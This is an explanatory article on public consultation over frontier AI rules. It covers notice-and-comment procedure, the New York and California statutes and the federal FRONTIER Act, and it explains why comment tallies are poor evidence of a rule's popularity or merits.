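# Public consultation on frontier AI rules: what comments and hearings can show

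## What is public consultation on frontier AI rules, and where does it take place?

In a public consultation, a government asks people outside it for views or evidence before it makes a decision. Governments consulting on artificial intelligence rules usually invite written comments on a draft and hold hearings before officials or legislators. A few also convene deliberative forums, groups of people chosen largely at random who study a question before giving a view. Frontier AI rules are binding requirements on the companies that build the most capable general AI models, such as a duty to publish a safety plan or report a serious incident. By December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had enacted statutes on these models, the European Union had its AI Act, and a federal bill was before the US Congress.

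People cite consultations as evidence of a rule's popularity or of its merits, meaning whether it would achieve its purpose without too great a burden. A comment can bear on the merits if it includes evidence, such as a company's record of how many staff hours an incident report takes. A tally of comments for and against is poor evidence on the merits, and it is an unreliable measure even of popularity because commenters are self-selected and may differ from everyone else.

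California and New York define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification. The amount of computing is only a proxy for how dangerous a model is. In both states, the heavier duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

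### Statutes, rules, guidance and voluntary codes

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. A rule, or regulation, is a set of binding requirements that an agency writes under a power the statute gives it. Rulemaking is the process of writing a rule. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Rulemaking Process* (2011) describes regulations as how agencies implement statutes and set specific requirements. Comments to an agency can affect only what the statute leaves open. If a legislature has fixed a reporting deadline at 72 hours, the agency cannot extend it to 96, however many commenters request it.

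Guidance is an agency's explanation of how it reads the law or intends to apply it. It creates no new legal duty, but companies have good reason to follow it. In September 2026, New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS), which also administers the RAISE Act, sent financial firms a letter on cybersecurity risk assessments. DFS said the letter contained no new rules, but it sets the standard that examiners will use in future inquiries, according to WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Guidance On Risk Assessments* (2026).

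Federal agencies may issue guidance without asking for public comment. In 1976 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, recommended that they normally take comment when guidance is likely to have a substantial effect on the public. The recommendation did not cover interpretations set out in individual cases. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, voted on 1 July 2026 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement about when federal law overrides state AI laws, and the privacy group EPIC filed its objections on 31 July, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

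A voluntary code applies only to those who sign it, and often does not legally bind even them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI policies, includes the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 20 leading AI companies signed in 2024. It also describes agreements under which five developers give a federal testing centre access to their models before release. Such agreements are not rules, so the public has no formal opportunity to comment on them.

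### How notice and comment works

Notice and comment is the ordinary US procedure for making a federal rule. Its core is section 553 of title 5 of the US Code, a short section available on the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* page.

The agency first publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official daily publication. The notice must give the time, place and nature of the proceeding and the agency's legal authority for the rule. It must also contain either the terms or substance of the rule or a description of the subjects and issues involved. An agency may therefore lawfully seek comment without printing a draft text, although most print one. A White House office reviews significant proposals before publication. *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025), from Harvard's environmental and energy law programme, puts the usual length of that review at up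 to 90 days.

The agency then opens a docket, the official file of the proceeding, where anyone can read the proposal, supporting materials and comments online. The Administrative Procedure Act sets no minimum comment period, but a presidential order recommends at least 60 days, and agencies allow longer for some complex rules. During that time, "interested persons" may submit "written data, views, or arguments". The statute therefore allows both evidence and opinion, and the agency has to sort them afterwards.

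In most cases, section 553 lets the agency choose whether to hold an in-person hearing. A few statutes require the agency to decide on a formal record after a hearing, and a more trial-like procedure then applies.

After the comment period closes, the agency must consider all relevant comments that arrived on time. If it goes ahead, it publishes the final rule with a preamble that, according to ACUS's *Rulemaking*, explains the rule's basis and purpose and responds to every significant issue in the comments. This duty doesn't depend on how many people raise an issue. If the agency receives ten thousand copies of one letter, it has to answer the letter's points only once, and it must also respond if a single engineer finds a real flaw in the proposal. A rule that imposes new duties normally takes effect no sooner than 30 days after publication.

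Finally, someone whom the rule harms can challenge it in court. Judges ask whether the agency had the power to make the rule, whether it followed the required procedure, and whether its reasoning was arbitrary. An agency that ignored a serious objection may lose for that reason, which gives commenters with good evidence some leverage. But the court does not decide whether the rule was the best available, so it can uphold a poor rule that the agency explained competently or strike down a useful one over a procedural mistake.

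Section 553's notice-and-comment requirement does not cover military and foreign affairs functions, and an agency can skip it for "good cause" if it finds the process impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Agencies also issue interim rules, which usually take effect before the agency has considered comments. In November 2026 the Commerce Department chose an interim rule to deal with Chinese developers renting restricted chips through overseas data centres, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Anyone with an interest may petition an agency at any time to make, amend or repeal a rule.

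### Requests for information and legislative hearings

A request for information invites views or evidence before an agency has proposed a rule, or when it may never write one. The federal *Glossary of Rulemaking Terms* describes a more developed version, the advance notice of proposed rulemaking, in which the agency outlines an action it is considering and asks the public specific questions. Both can supply facts before officials have committed themselves. But the agency does not have to reply point by point, and without a draft, respondents cannot test whether a particular requirement would work. Officials also learn much less from a company's general statement that reporting is burdensome than from its estimate of the cost of a specific form.

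At a legislative hearing, witnesses speak to a committee of elected members about a bill or a general subject. In the US Congress the committee invites the witnesses; many state committees let members of the public sign up to speak. Legislators can question a witness directly, which a written docket does not allow, but they have no duty to respond to what they hear. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, opposed a broad Connecticut AI bill at a committee hearing on 4 March 2026 and asked the governor for a veto two months later. He signed the bill anyway, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts, and no procedure required anyone to explain why CCIA's objections had failed.

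CSIS reports that an early version of the RAISE Act would have required developers to undergo outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California legislators added a similar requirement to their own bill in July 2025 and later removed it, while Illinois kept one. These amendments are decent evidence that opponents influenced the bills. But without a reasoned response to objections, like the preamble to a federal rule, it is hard to tell whether opponents had the better argument about cost or simply more support.

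### Who can make rules for frontier developers

New York has the broadest state rulemaking power currently enacted. Governor Kathy Hochul first signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It creates an office within DFS, now named the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). The office may adopt any regulations it needs to implement the Act, and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements if it decides they would help safety and transparency. The second power matters more for consultation because it lets the office go beyond the duties that legislators wrote into the Act.

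Much of the practical detail has so far come through guidance. DIGIT has opened an online portal, and large developers must register by 1 January. The statute requires them to send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models every three months, or on another agreed schedule. Current DFS guidance sets the filing deadline at 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter, according to National Law Review. Its account mentions no comment period, and it is unclear whether DFS consulted the public on this guidance. DFS may not have had to, because New York law, like federal law, requires notice and comment for rules but exempts purely explanatory statements, forms and instructions. That exemption would not cover a new reporting duty created under the office's wider power.

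Members of the public can also report a suspected critical safety incident, such as when loss of control of a model causes injury. The office must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and has nearly the same content as New York's RAISE Act. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two states require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. The main difference for consultation is that California's agencies have much less room to write rules. The state's Department of Technology is to recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, but the legislature decides whether to adopt them. California has already consulted on this subject.

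In the European Union, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. The Act's threshold for presuming that a model poses systemic risk is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the Commission can also designate smaller models as posing such a risk. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began in August 2026. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted in consultation with companies, researchers and civil society groups. To change the threshold, the Commission must adopt a further legal act, and it normally posts drafts of such acts online for four weeks of public feedback.

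At the federal level in the United States there is still no binding rule specifically for frontier developers; a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 never took effect. The most detailed plan for new ones is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and require that official to use notice and comment for every regulation. Three sets of regulations would be due within 180 days of enactment:

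- minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which large developers set out how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk
- licensing and oversight of independent verification organisations, which would assess the very largest developers
- criteria for deciding when a change to a model or a framework is significant enough to trigger further duties

Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes this authority as "narrow". For example, the Under Secretary could raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but could not lower them, so a commenter with evidence that some smaller models are dangerous would have to take it to Congress. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could then demand a rapid hearing, but the summary mentions no public comment on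 such orders.

The 180-day deadlines leave little time for consultation. Suppose the White House took 90 days to review a proposal and 45 to review the final version, both ordinary according to Harvard EELP, and the public had the recommended 60 days to comment. Those steps alone would take 195 days, before any time to draft the rule or read the comments. The reviews can go faster, and the agency could also shorten the comment period, since the law sets no minimum. For comparison, Congress passed a law on stablecoins, digital tokens pegged to a currency, in July 2025. One of the main bank regulators issued its final rule on 21 October 2026, according to Legal 500's *Blockchain And Digital Assets News And Trends* (2026). That took an established agency fifteen months, whereas the FRONTIER Act would assign rulemaking to an official whose post does not yet exist.

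The bill's text is also still changing. As introduced, it would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, areas that New York and California regulate. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would let stronger state laws stand, but ten days later Broadband Breakfast noted that the full new text was not yet public. Trahan may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. A new Congress begins in January 2027, and any bill not enacted by then will generally have to be reintroduced.

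### Why frontier AI is a hard case

Notice and comment works best when many parties know about a proposal and hold different relevant evidence. Frontier AI differs from this situation in several ways.

Frontier AI rules apply to very few firms. The FRONTIER Act's top tier would cover only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. An agency that regulates thousands of factories can compare their cost estimates and identify outliers. This check is weak when there are only a handful of developers, each with a great deal at stake and its own way of working.

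Those firms also hold much of the evidence. In New York, developers send risk summaries about internal use to the state confidentially, incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security. Some of this secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of a model's theft could help someone steal another. But DIGIT's first public report, with anonymised and aggregated incident data, is not due until 2028, so anyone who comments on a New York reporting rule in 2027 will probably not have seen what developers report under the existing one.

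AI changes quickly compared with the rulemaking process. According to CSIS, Anthropic gave its Mythos model a restricted release in April 2026 after the model reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities, and by June the White House had issued an order setting up voluntary federal testing. A single proposed rule can take longer than that to get through White House review and public comment. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Utah legislator Doug Fiefia making a similar point about a provision in a federal proposal that would block state laws for three years: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Evidence can also become outdated, because developers may have replaced the models covered in a careful study by the time an agency reads it.

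The people who bear the risk may never hear of the proceeding. Neighbours of a proposed chemical plant know it could affect them and can attend a hearing. The RAISE Act addresses incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and nobody can say in advance who those people will be or whether they live in New York. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their 2026 vote for Congress. Even so, few of these voters are likely to follow a state financial regulator's rulemaking notices.

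### Open campaigns, false comments and hidden sponsors

Disputes about consultations are often about whether opposition to a rule is "real". The word covers at least three situations, which need different evidence and different responses.

In an openly organised campaign, a company, union, advocacy group or other group asks people to take part and does not hide its role. It may supply a template letter, and the agency may receive thousands of identical copies. If the people who sent them exist and agreed to the message, this is ordinary political activity. The identical wording shows only that someone organised the comments. CCIA's veto letter in Connecticut, signed by one of its own staff, was open advocacy.

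False comments are submissions in which the name or the view is not genuine. The named person may not exist or may never have heard of the proposal. Investigators have to establish who wrote and authorised each comment, for instance by contacting the people named. A campaign with a publicly known sponsor can still file false comments, for example if a contractor paid per signature invents some of them.

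In hidden sponsorship, the commenters may be real and sincere, but someone has concealed who pays for or controls the campaign. Suppose an AI developer secretly funded a small-business group that urged its members to oppose an audit rule. Investigators who contacted the members would find nothing wrong, because the members did write the letters and may well believe them. To uncover the funding, investigators would need financial records, contracts or insider testimony.

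Manufactured opposition is opposition that relies on false comments or hidden sponsorship while passing for the independent view of many people. Manufactured support is the same practice in favour of a proposal. Open organising is neither, however large or well funded it is. Either kind of deception undermines claims about how many people hold a view and how independently they reached it, but does not by itself refute an argument in the comments. For example, a reporting form that would expose security flaws still needs fixing even if the person who pointed out the problem used a stolen name.

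## What can a comment record show about the merits of a rule?

A single comment can contain several kinds of material that bear on a rule's merits in different ways. Suppose an agency proposes that AI developers report serious incidents within 24 hours, and an engineer at one developer writes to point out that the reporting form requires developers to state the incident's cause, which investigators can rarely establish in a day. Her team spent 60 hours on its last incident report. She would prefer a 72-hour deadline, and this is her third letter on the subject.

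Her point about the form combines a fact with an argument, and officials can check it against the form and the records of past investigations. Whether it is true doesn't depend on who she is or how many people agree with her. If she is right, the rule as drafted will produce a lot of guesses about causes, but that doesn't make the whole rule bad. The agency could keep the 24-hour deadline and drop the question about causes, or it could decide that an early warning is worth some wrong guesses.

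The 60 hours describe how the rule would affect her. Perhaps only her company has this information, so a comment may be the agency's best chance of getting it. But she has a stake in the outcome, and officials would need timesheets to check the figure. One team's experience also shows only that a report can take that long. More comments do help here, because twenty teams that each give their own hours provide twenty cases. Those teams may have commented because their reports took unusually long, though, so their average could be well above the industry's.

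Her wish for 72 hours is a preference. The agency can learn from it what she wants, but not whether a longer deadline would lead to better reports. If she has a good reason for the preference, the agency can assess that reason as an argument.

The third letter suggests that she holds her view strongly. People rarely write three times about something that doesn't matter to them, whereas sending a ready-made message takes seconds, so effort is a rough guide to strength of feeling. It doesn't show whether she is right, since a false rumour about a rule can also produce furious letters.

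### How US law treats the number of comments

An agency must respond to significant comments, but this duty does not require it to tally comments for and against the proposal. Courts generally treat a comment as significant if it raises a point that, if true, would give the agency reason to change the proposal.

The clearest ruling against counting comments is the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council Inc v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (1987), a dispute over water pollution permits. Industry groups argued that the record did not support one of the rules, citing opposing comments from companies and trade associations that spoke for "hundreds of companies and thousands of dischargers". Only several states, an environmental group and the enforcement arm of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had taken the other side. The court replied in a footnote that commenters do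 not win "by sheer weight of numbers". The test was whether the record contained substantial evidence for the rule.

Another part of the same case shows that comments can persuade an agency to adopt a rule it has no legal power to make. In 1982 EPA proposed to drop its ban on building new industrial plants before they had a discharge permit. Comments persuaded it to reinstate the ban in 1984 instead. The court then struck the ban down because Congress had given EPA power over discharges but not over construction.

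The Supreme Court restated in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that an agency must consider and respond to significant comments when a rule requires public comment. Lawyers often cite this statement, which describes settled law accurately but was not needed to decide the case. The Labor Department had reversed its view of whether mortgage loan officers qualify for overtime pay without first asking for comment. The Court held that the department did not have to ask, because it was only interpreting an existing rule.

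In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the agency's duty to respond to comments decided the outcome. EPA had announced that it would reject more than 20 states' plans for limiting ozone pollution that drifts into other states, and it proposed one federal plan to cover them all. Other courts then put some of the rejections on hold, so the plan reached fewer states than EPA had assumed. By five votes to four, the justices found that commenters had warned EPA about this possibility and that EPA had probably failed to give a reasoned answer. *Supreme Court Clarifies Requirement for Agencies to Respond to Public Comments* (2024), a summary by the law firm Nossaman, concludes that a court may find a rule unlawful if the agency gives no reasoned response.

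Justice Barrett, in dissent, read the same comments as complaining only that EPA had proposed a federal plan before it finally rejected the state ones. Cooley PubCo (2024) reports that she doubted the commenters had raised the objection about emissions limits with the "reasonable specificity" that the Clean Air Act requires. She and the majority disagreed about whether anyone had made the point clearly enough, and neither relied on how many commenters had made it.

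*Ohio* is weaker authority than a full judgment because the Court only paused the rule while the lawsuit continued, having found that the challengers were likely to win. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *The Supreme Court Pauses the Good Neighbor Plan* criticises the justices for deciding such an important public health matter on the emergency docket, without full briefing. The ruling also doesn't settle whether the plan was good, since EPA might have had a sound answer that it failed to write down.

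These cases concern what a court looks for when someone challenges a rule. They do not forbid officials to notice that a proposal has drawn 50,000 objections. Many letters might lead an agency to look again at a section that people have found confusing, but the agency cannot use their number in place of evidence. The Technology Policy Institute's *Does It Matter if Millions of People Send Comments to the FCC?* argues that the length of an agency's reply should depend on the depth of the argument, and quotes a 2008 task force that thought hearing every distinct viewpoint mattered more than hearing from large numbers of people.

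### Why a tally can misstate public opinion

Comment records are an unreliable measure even of a rule's popularity, because people choose whether to comment. A short calculation shows how large the resulting error can be.

Let p be the share of the public that opposes a rule, and suppose that everyone else supports it. A fraction a of the opponents send a comment, and a fraction b of the supporters do. In a population of N people, the agency then receives N × p × a comments against the rule and N × (1 − p) × b in favour. To get the opponents' share of the record, divide their comments by the total. N cancels, leaving:

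opponents' share of comments = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If supporters and opponents of a rule comment at the same rate, each side's share of the comments equals its share of the public. In a hypothetical population of ten million adults, 30% oppose the rule and the rest support it. One in 1,000 opponents comments, compared with one in 20,000 supporters. The three million opponents therefore send 3,000 comments, and the seven million supporters send 350. Opponents supply about 90% of the comments, although they make up 30% of the public.

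A much smaller difference in comment rates can reverse a majority. Opponents outnumber supporters in the record whenever a/b is greater than (1 − p)/p, which is 7/3 in this example, so they need to be only about two and a third times as likely to comment. The majority in the record can also reverse again without anyone changing their mind. If a campaign raised supporters' comment rate to one in 2,000, they would send 3,500 comments, and opponents' share of comments would fall to 46%.

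A larger record does not correct the error. If both rates were ten times higher, the agency would receive 33,500 comments, and opponents would still supply 90% of them. A larger record may even be more misleading, because it looks more precise. A pollster who surveyed 3,350 randomly chosen people could claim a margin of error of about one percentage point, but this tally is off by 60 points. A random sample of 1,000 adults would usually come within three points of the truth.

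Officials could infer public opinion from the tally if they knew how much more likely one side was to comment than the other. The docket does not contain this ratio, and the result depends heavily on it. The table shows the true level of opposition under different assumptions about this ratio when 90% of comments oppose a rule.

| Opponents' rate of commenting, relative to supporters' | Share of the public that opposes the rule |
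|---|---|
| Half as high | 95% |
| The same | 90% |
| 3 times as high | 75% |
| 9 times as high | 50% |
| 20 times as high | 31% |
| 100 times as high | 8% |

Opponents of frontier AI rules may well tend to comment at a higher rate than supporters, because the few companies that bear the costs follow these proposals closely and most of the people at risk do not. But a well-organised safety group could skew a record the other way, and the same formula would then exaggerate support.

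The calculation also assumes that everyone has a view. Most people have probably never thought about how many computing operations should make a model subject to regulation. They don't submit comments, so 90% of the comments in a docket could oppose a rule even if hardly anyone in the state has an opinion on it.

### Are large numbers of commenters likely to be right?

A more ambitious argument for counting comments treats them as judgements about the facts. If most of the people who studied a proposal think it will fail, perhaps it will. The mathematical basis for this idea is the jury theorem that the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785.

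Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that an odd number n of people vote on it. Each has the same chance c of being right, and they make their mistakes independently. The chance that the majority is right is the sum, over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, of:

C(n, k) × c^k × (1 − c)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k people are right. The theorem shows that if c is above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises with n and approaches certainty.

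If three people are each right 60% of the time, all three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, a little more often than any one of them. Even if each person is right only 55% of the time, a majority of 101 people is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 is right more than 99.9% of the time.

If 1,001 commenters each had a 55% chance of being right about a rule and made their mistakes independently, the majority would almost certainly be right. But people who send a template letter don't make their mistakes independently. When 1,001 people send one advocacy group's letter without examining its argument, the agency has received a single judgement, which still has only a 55% chance of being right.

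Even a minority of copied letters can make the majority much less reliable. Suppose that 201 of the 1,001 commenters repeat a template and the other 800 think for themselves. The independent commenters will split at around 440 to 360 in favour of the right answer. If the template is right, the majority will almost certainly be right too, but if it is wrong, its 201 votes bring the wrong side to about 561, and the majority will almost certainly be wrong. The majority is therefore right only about as often as the template's author, 55% of the time.

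Some people surely do read a template letter and send it only if they agree, so their judgements have a little independence. But Condorcet's theorem requires the votes of everyone who formed a judgement, and the agency never hears from those who read the letter and rejected it. If a group emails 100,000 members and 10,000 send the letter, the other 90,000 may have disagreed, been busy or never opened the message.

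Independence can also fail without a template, such as when commenters have all read the same mistaken news story. And if each person is more likely to be wrong than right, the theorem implies that adding people makes a correct majority less likely. If each person has a 45% chance of being right, a majority of 1,001 is right less than 0.1% of the time. On a technical question about training runs, no one can assume that the average commenter is more likely to be right than wrong.

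### California's consultation on its definitions

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is a good test of these ideas because it spells out what makes a definition a good one. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". According to the California Department of Technology, it has to take into account:

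- similar thresholds in federal law and international standards
- input from stakeholders, including academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- how far people can tell, before they start to train or deploy a model, whether a definition covers them
- how complicated it is to work this out
- how far someone other than the developer can verify the answer

The department collected views through an online form with a section for each definition. Anyone could respond, but the department promised to review only responses that arrived before 1 June 2026. It also asked respondents not to include confidential information, which is understandable because it might publish the responses with the senders' names. But this request probably kept out some of the best evidence. A developer's own record of how much computing power it used would show whether an outsider's estimate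 is accurate, but few companies would put that record on a public form.

This procedure is closer to a request for information than to notice and comment, because the department doesn't have to answer each point. An earlier version of the bill would have let the state's attorney general change the definition by regulation. The final version has the department advise the legislature instead, as a committee analysis from the California Assembly explains. This change leaves commenters worse off in one way, because a California agency adopting a regulation must ordinarily explain why it accepted or rejected each objection, and legislators don't have to.

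*California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025) contains the kind of material that would make a consultation response useful, though it was written as an article rather than a submission. Many companies adapt "open-weight" models, whose developers publish the trained model for others to download. The computing power used in the original training counts towards the legal threshold, but the Chinese company Alibaba did not disclose how much it used to train its Qwen models. A company that adapts Qwen and the regulators overseeing it may therefore not know whether the resulting model is over the threshold.

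Curl adds that Airbnb, which uses Qwen extensively, might technically become a frontier developer if it fine-tuned the model for customer service. Officials can check this claim against the statute, and it looks doubtful. The law defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. On the most natural reading, the computing Alibaba used to train Qwen would not count as Airbnb's. This reading makes it easier for companies to tell whether the law covers them, because they know how much computing they used themselves. But it also strengthens another of Curl's worries, that companies could offer products near the frontier and escape the law by building on someone else's model.

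His point about verification still holds. Outsiders often estimate training computation by multiplying the number of a model's parameters (its adjustable internal values) by the number of text fragments it trained on, times six. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion fragments would come to about 6 × 10^25 operations, below the threshold. If outsiders know only that the number of fragments was between 10 and 40 trillion, their estimate ranges from 3 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26, so they cannot tell whether the model is above or below the threshold.

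A commenter could find a similar weakness in the requirement that developers be able to tell in advance whether a model will be covered. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later trains it further with another 2 × 10^25. The law adds later training to the original run, so the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is now over the threshold. The company may not have planned the later training when it began.

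A single comment that sets out either problem would give the department something to check against a criterion in the statute, even if nobody else supported it. Ten thousand letters urging the state to scrap the definition because it will hurt innovation would count as stakeholder input, so the department should read them. But unless they contained some fact or argument, they would not help the department judge whether developers can predict their status or outsiders can verify it. Their number would matter if each came from a different company describing its own failed attempt to work out whether the law applied, because the department would then know that the problem was common as well as real.

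A comment can prove that a definition is flawed without proving that another would be better. In its *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), submitted to an earlier California consultation, the legal research group LawAI accepts that computing thresholds are imperfect. For now, it still prefers them, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer alone, because computing thresholds are clear, measurable and verifiable and bear some relation to risk. It also urges the state to make them quick and easy to update.

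The proposed fixes have drawbacks. Curl would count all the computing behind a model but cover only companies with a substantial AI development business. That definition would be harder to apply because officials would have to decide what "substantial" means. He also discusses distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one and gets similar abilities with much less computing. Counting the larger model's computing would close this loophole, but outsiders would then have to estimate two undisclosed numbers instead of one.

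The department could also use forecasts as evidence. Crowell & Moring's *California's Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* cites an estimate that about 30 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The statute's term "frontier model" is meant to refer to a model at the frontier of AI development. If 200 models qualify, the threshold probably no longer identifies those models, and a commenter with good data on new training runs could help the department decide when to raise it.

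It is too early to tell which arguments persuaded the department. Its consultation page does not include any of the responses, and the State of California's list of required reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing as of August 2026. The AI safety recommendations that California released on 18 November are a separate document. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a state agency prepared them with four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. They propose baseline standards for all AI companies, so if legislators adopted them, fewer duties might depend on who counts as a frontier developer.

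### When public preferences should count

The discussion so far has covered only whether a rule works as a technical solution. Rules also settle questions of value, and the case for listening to large numbers of people is much stronger on those questions.

Suppose everyone agrees that a testing requirement would cut the yearly chance of an AI incident that kills 1,000 people from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, and would delay each new model by three months. On average, the rule would save one life every ten years. One person might think this far too little to justify holding back useful technology. Another might think society should accept more delay to prevent 1,000 deaths in a single disaster than to prevent 1,000 separate deaths. They accept the same numbers, so further engineering studies can't settle their disagreement. Officials who make the choice must use somebody's values, and it is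 reasonable to ask why those should be the officials' own.

*Rulemaking, Democracy, and Torrents of E-Mail*, by the legal scholar Nina Mendelson (2011), is the main source for this argument. Mendelson objects to the habit of treating mass comments as worthless and proposes that agencies consider the value preferences in them. Behind such proposals is a participatory ideal, which Moxley (2019) describes in a study of online rulemaking. On this view, digital tools let more people take part than paper ever allowed, and the sheer number of comments has democratic worth.

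Templates are also less of a problem for this argument than for Condorcet's. A person who copies a letter adds no independent judgement about the facts, but she may still be sincerely telling the agency what she wants. The Regulatory Review's *Democracy, Rulemaking, and Outpourings of Comments* makes a fair comparison with companies, which pay professionals to draft their submissions. Nobody dismisses a company's comment because its lawyers wrote it. The article also argues that individual comments usually give detailed reasons, not just a yes or no vote.

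The remaining disagreement with those who oppose counting comments is about how often the numbers should be a factor and how much weight they deserve. The Regulatory Review's *Preventing Mass Comment Wars* (2021) argues that agencies should not decide rules by popular vote, but it also holds that wide participation gives rulemaking a legitimacy it would otherwise lack, and it acknowledges Mendelson's point that numbers may sometimes be one factor.

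The answer depends partly on the statute, because the legislature may already have made the value choice. The D.C. Circuit noted in the water pollution case that a rule is unlawful if the agency relied on improper factors. An agency that must set a limit on health grounds alone, for example, cannot relax it because many people would rather have cheaper electricity. Other statutes leave more of the value choice open. In SB 53, "large frontier developer" is meant to cover "well-resourced" companies, and the threshold is currently $500 million in yearly revenue. Evidence on compliance costs can help show what a company with $400 million could afford. Californians' preferences are also relevant, because it is partly a question of value whether that company should fairly have the same duties as one a hundred times its size.

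Some preferences also rest on factual mistakes. A person may oppose a threshold because she believes it bans open-weight models, and might support it if she learned that it does not. Officials who only counted her letter would be acting on her mistake. They would respect her wishes better by correcting the error in their published response and, if many others shared it, by explaining the proposal again before deciding.

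The harder problem is measuring preferences. Even if they ought to count, a docket may not record them accurately, because the self-selection formula applies to opinions about fairness as it does to any others. Ten thousand letters against the $500 million line would come from roughly one Californian in 4,000. The letters could reveal a concern that officials had overlooked, and might give good reasons for it. To find out how many Californians share the concern, the department would have to ask people who had not written.

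## What evidence do commenters on AI rules supply, and do agencies act on it?

Agencies depend heavily on the evidence that people choose to send them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) gives the fullest account of this evidence for AI. In it, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues counted the sources that commenters cited in 40 US federal proceedings. It is harder to find out whether agencies act on this evidence. Few AI proceedings have ended in a final rule, so most research on that question covers rules in other fields, such as environmental regulation.

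### What commenters cite

Tran and colleagues searched the Federal Register for terms such as "large language model" and "frontier model" and got 208 results. They kept a docket, whether for a proposed rule or a request for information, if it was closely related to AI and the agency had later responded with a document such as guidance or a report. Proposals that an agency dropped should therefore not be in their sample. The 40 remaining dockets came from 10 agencies and held 13,698 comments.

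The researchers then removed about four-fifths of the comments, leaving 2,664. Most of those removed, 10,452, were less than two pages long, and individuals wrote at least 8,327 of these short comments. The researchers also removed near-identical letters from mass comment campaigns, files with little readable text such as spreadsheets and images, and any attachment after the first.

These exclusions make sense in a study of citations, because a one-paragraph comment rarely has any. But a half-page letter can contain good evidence, such as a nurse's account of how an AI system misread a patient's chart. The researchers also excluded any incident records that an AI developer filed as a spreadsheet. They print one pair of letters that they treated as duplicates, in which an animation artist and the owner of a small animation business make the same complaint about AI companies in almost the same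 words. The second letter adds no new argument, but it shows the agency that business owners share the artists' complaint.

A language model extracted the citations. In a test on hand-labeled comments, it found between 81% and 90% of the citations, depending on their format, and about four-fifths of the citations it returned were correct. Just over half of the final 26,540 citations were to websites, which ranged from technical reports to company blog posts. Another 5,364 were to research articles, 5,095 to government sources and 1,678 to legal sources.

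Longer comments contain more citations, so the researchers compared commenters with a regression that adjusts for length. In simplified form, their model is:

log(expected citations) = constant + commenter type + 1.26 × log(words) + organisation + docket

The figure of 1.26 means that a comment twice as long has about 2.4 times as many citations (2^1.26). The organisation term accounts for organisations that comment often and cite heavily every time. The docket term does the same for agencies that ask more technical questions. A business comment of typical length has about four citations, and the table compares other commenters with a business that writes the same amount.

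| Commenter | All citations | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| University | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.2 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Government body | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Individual | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

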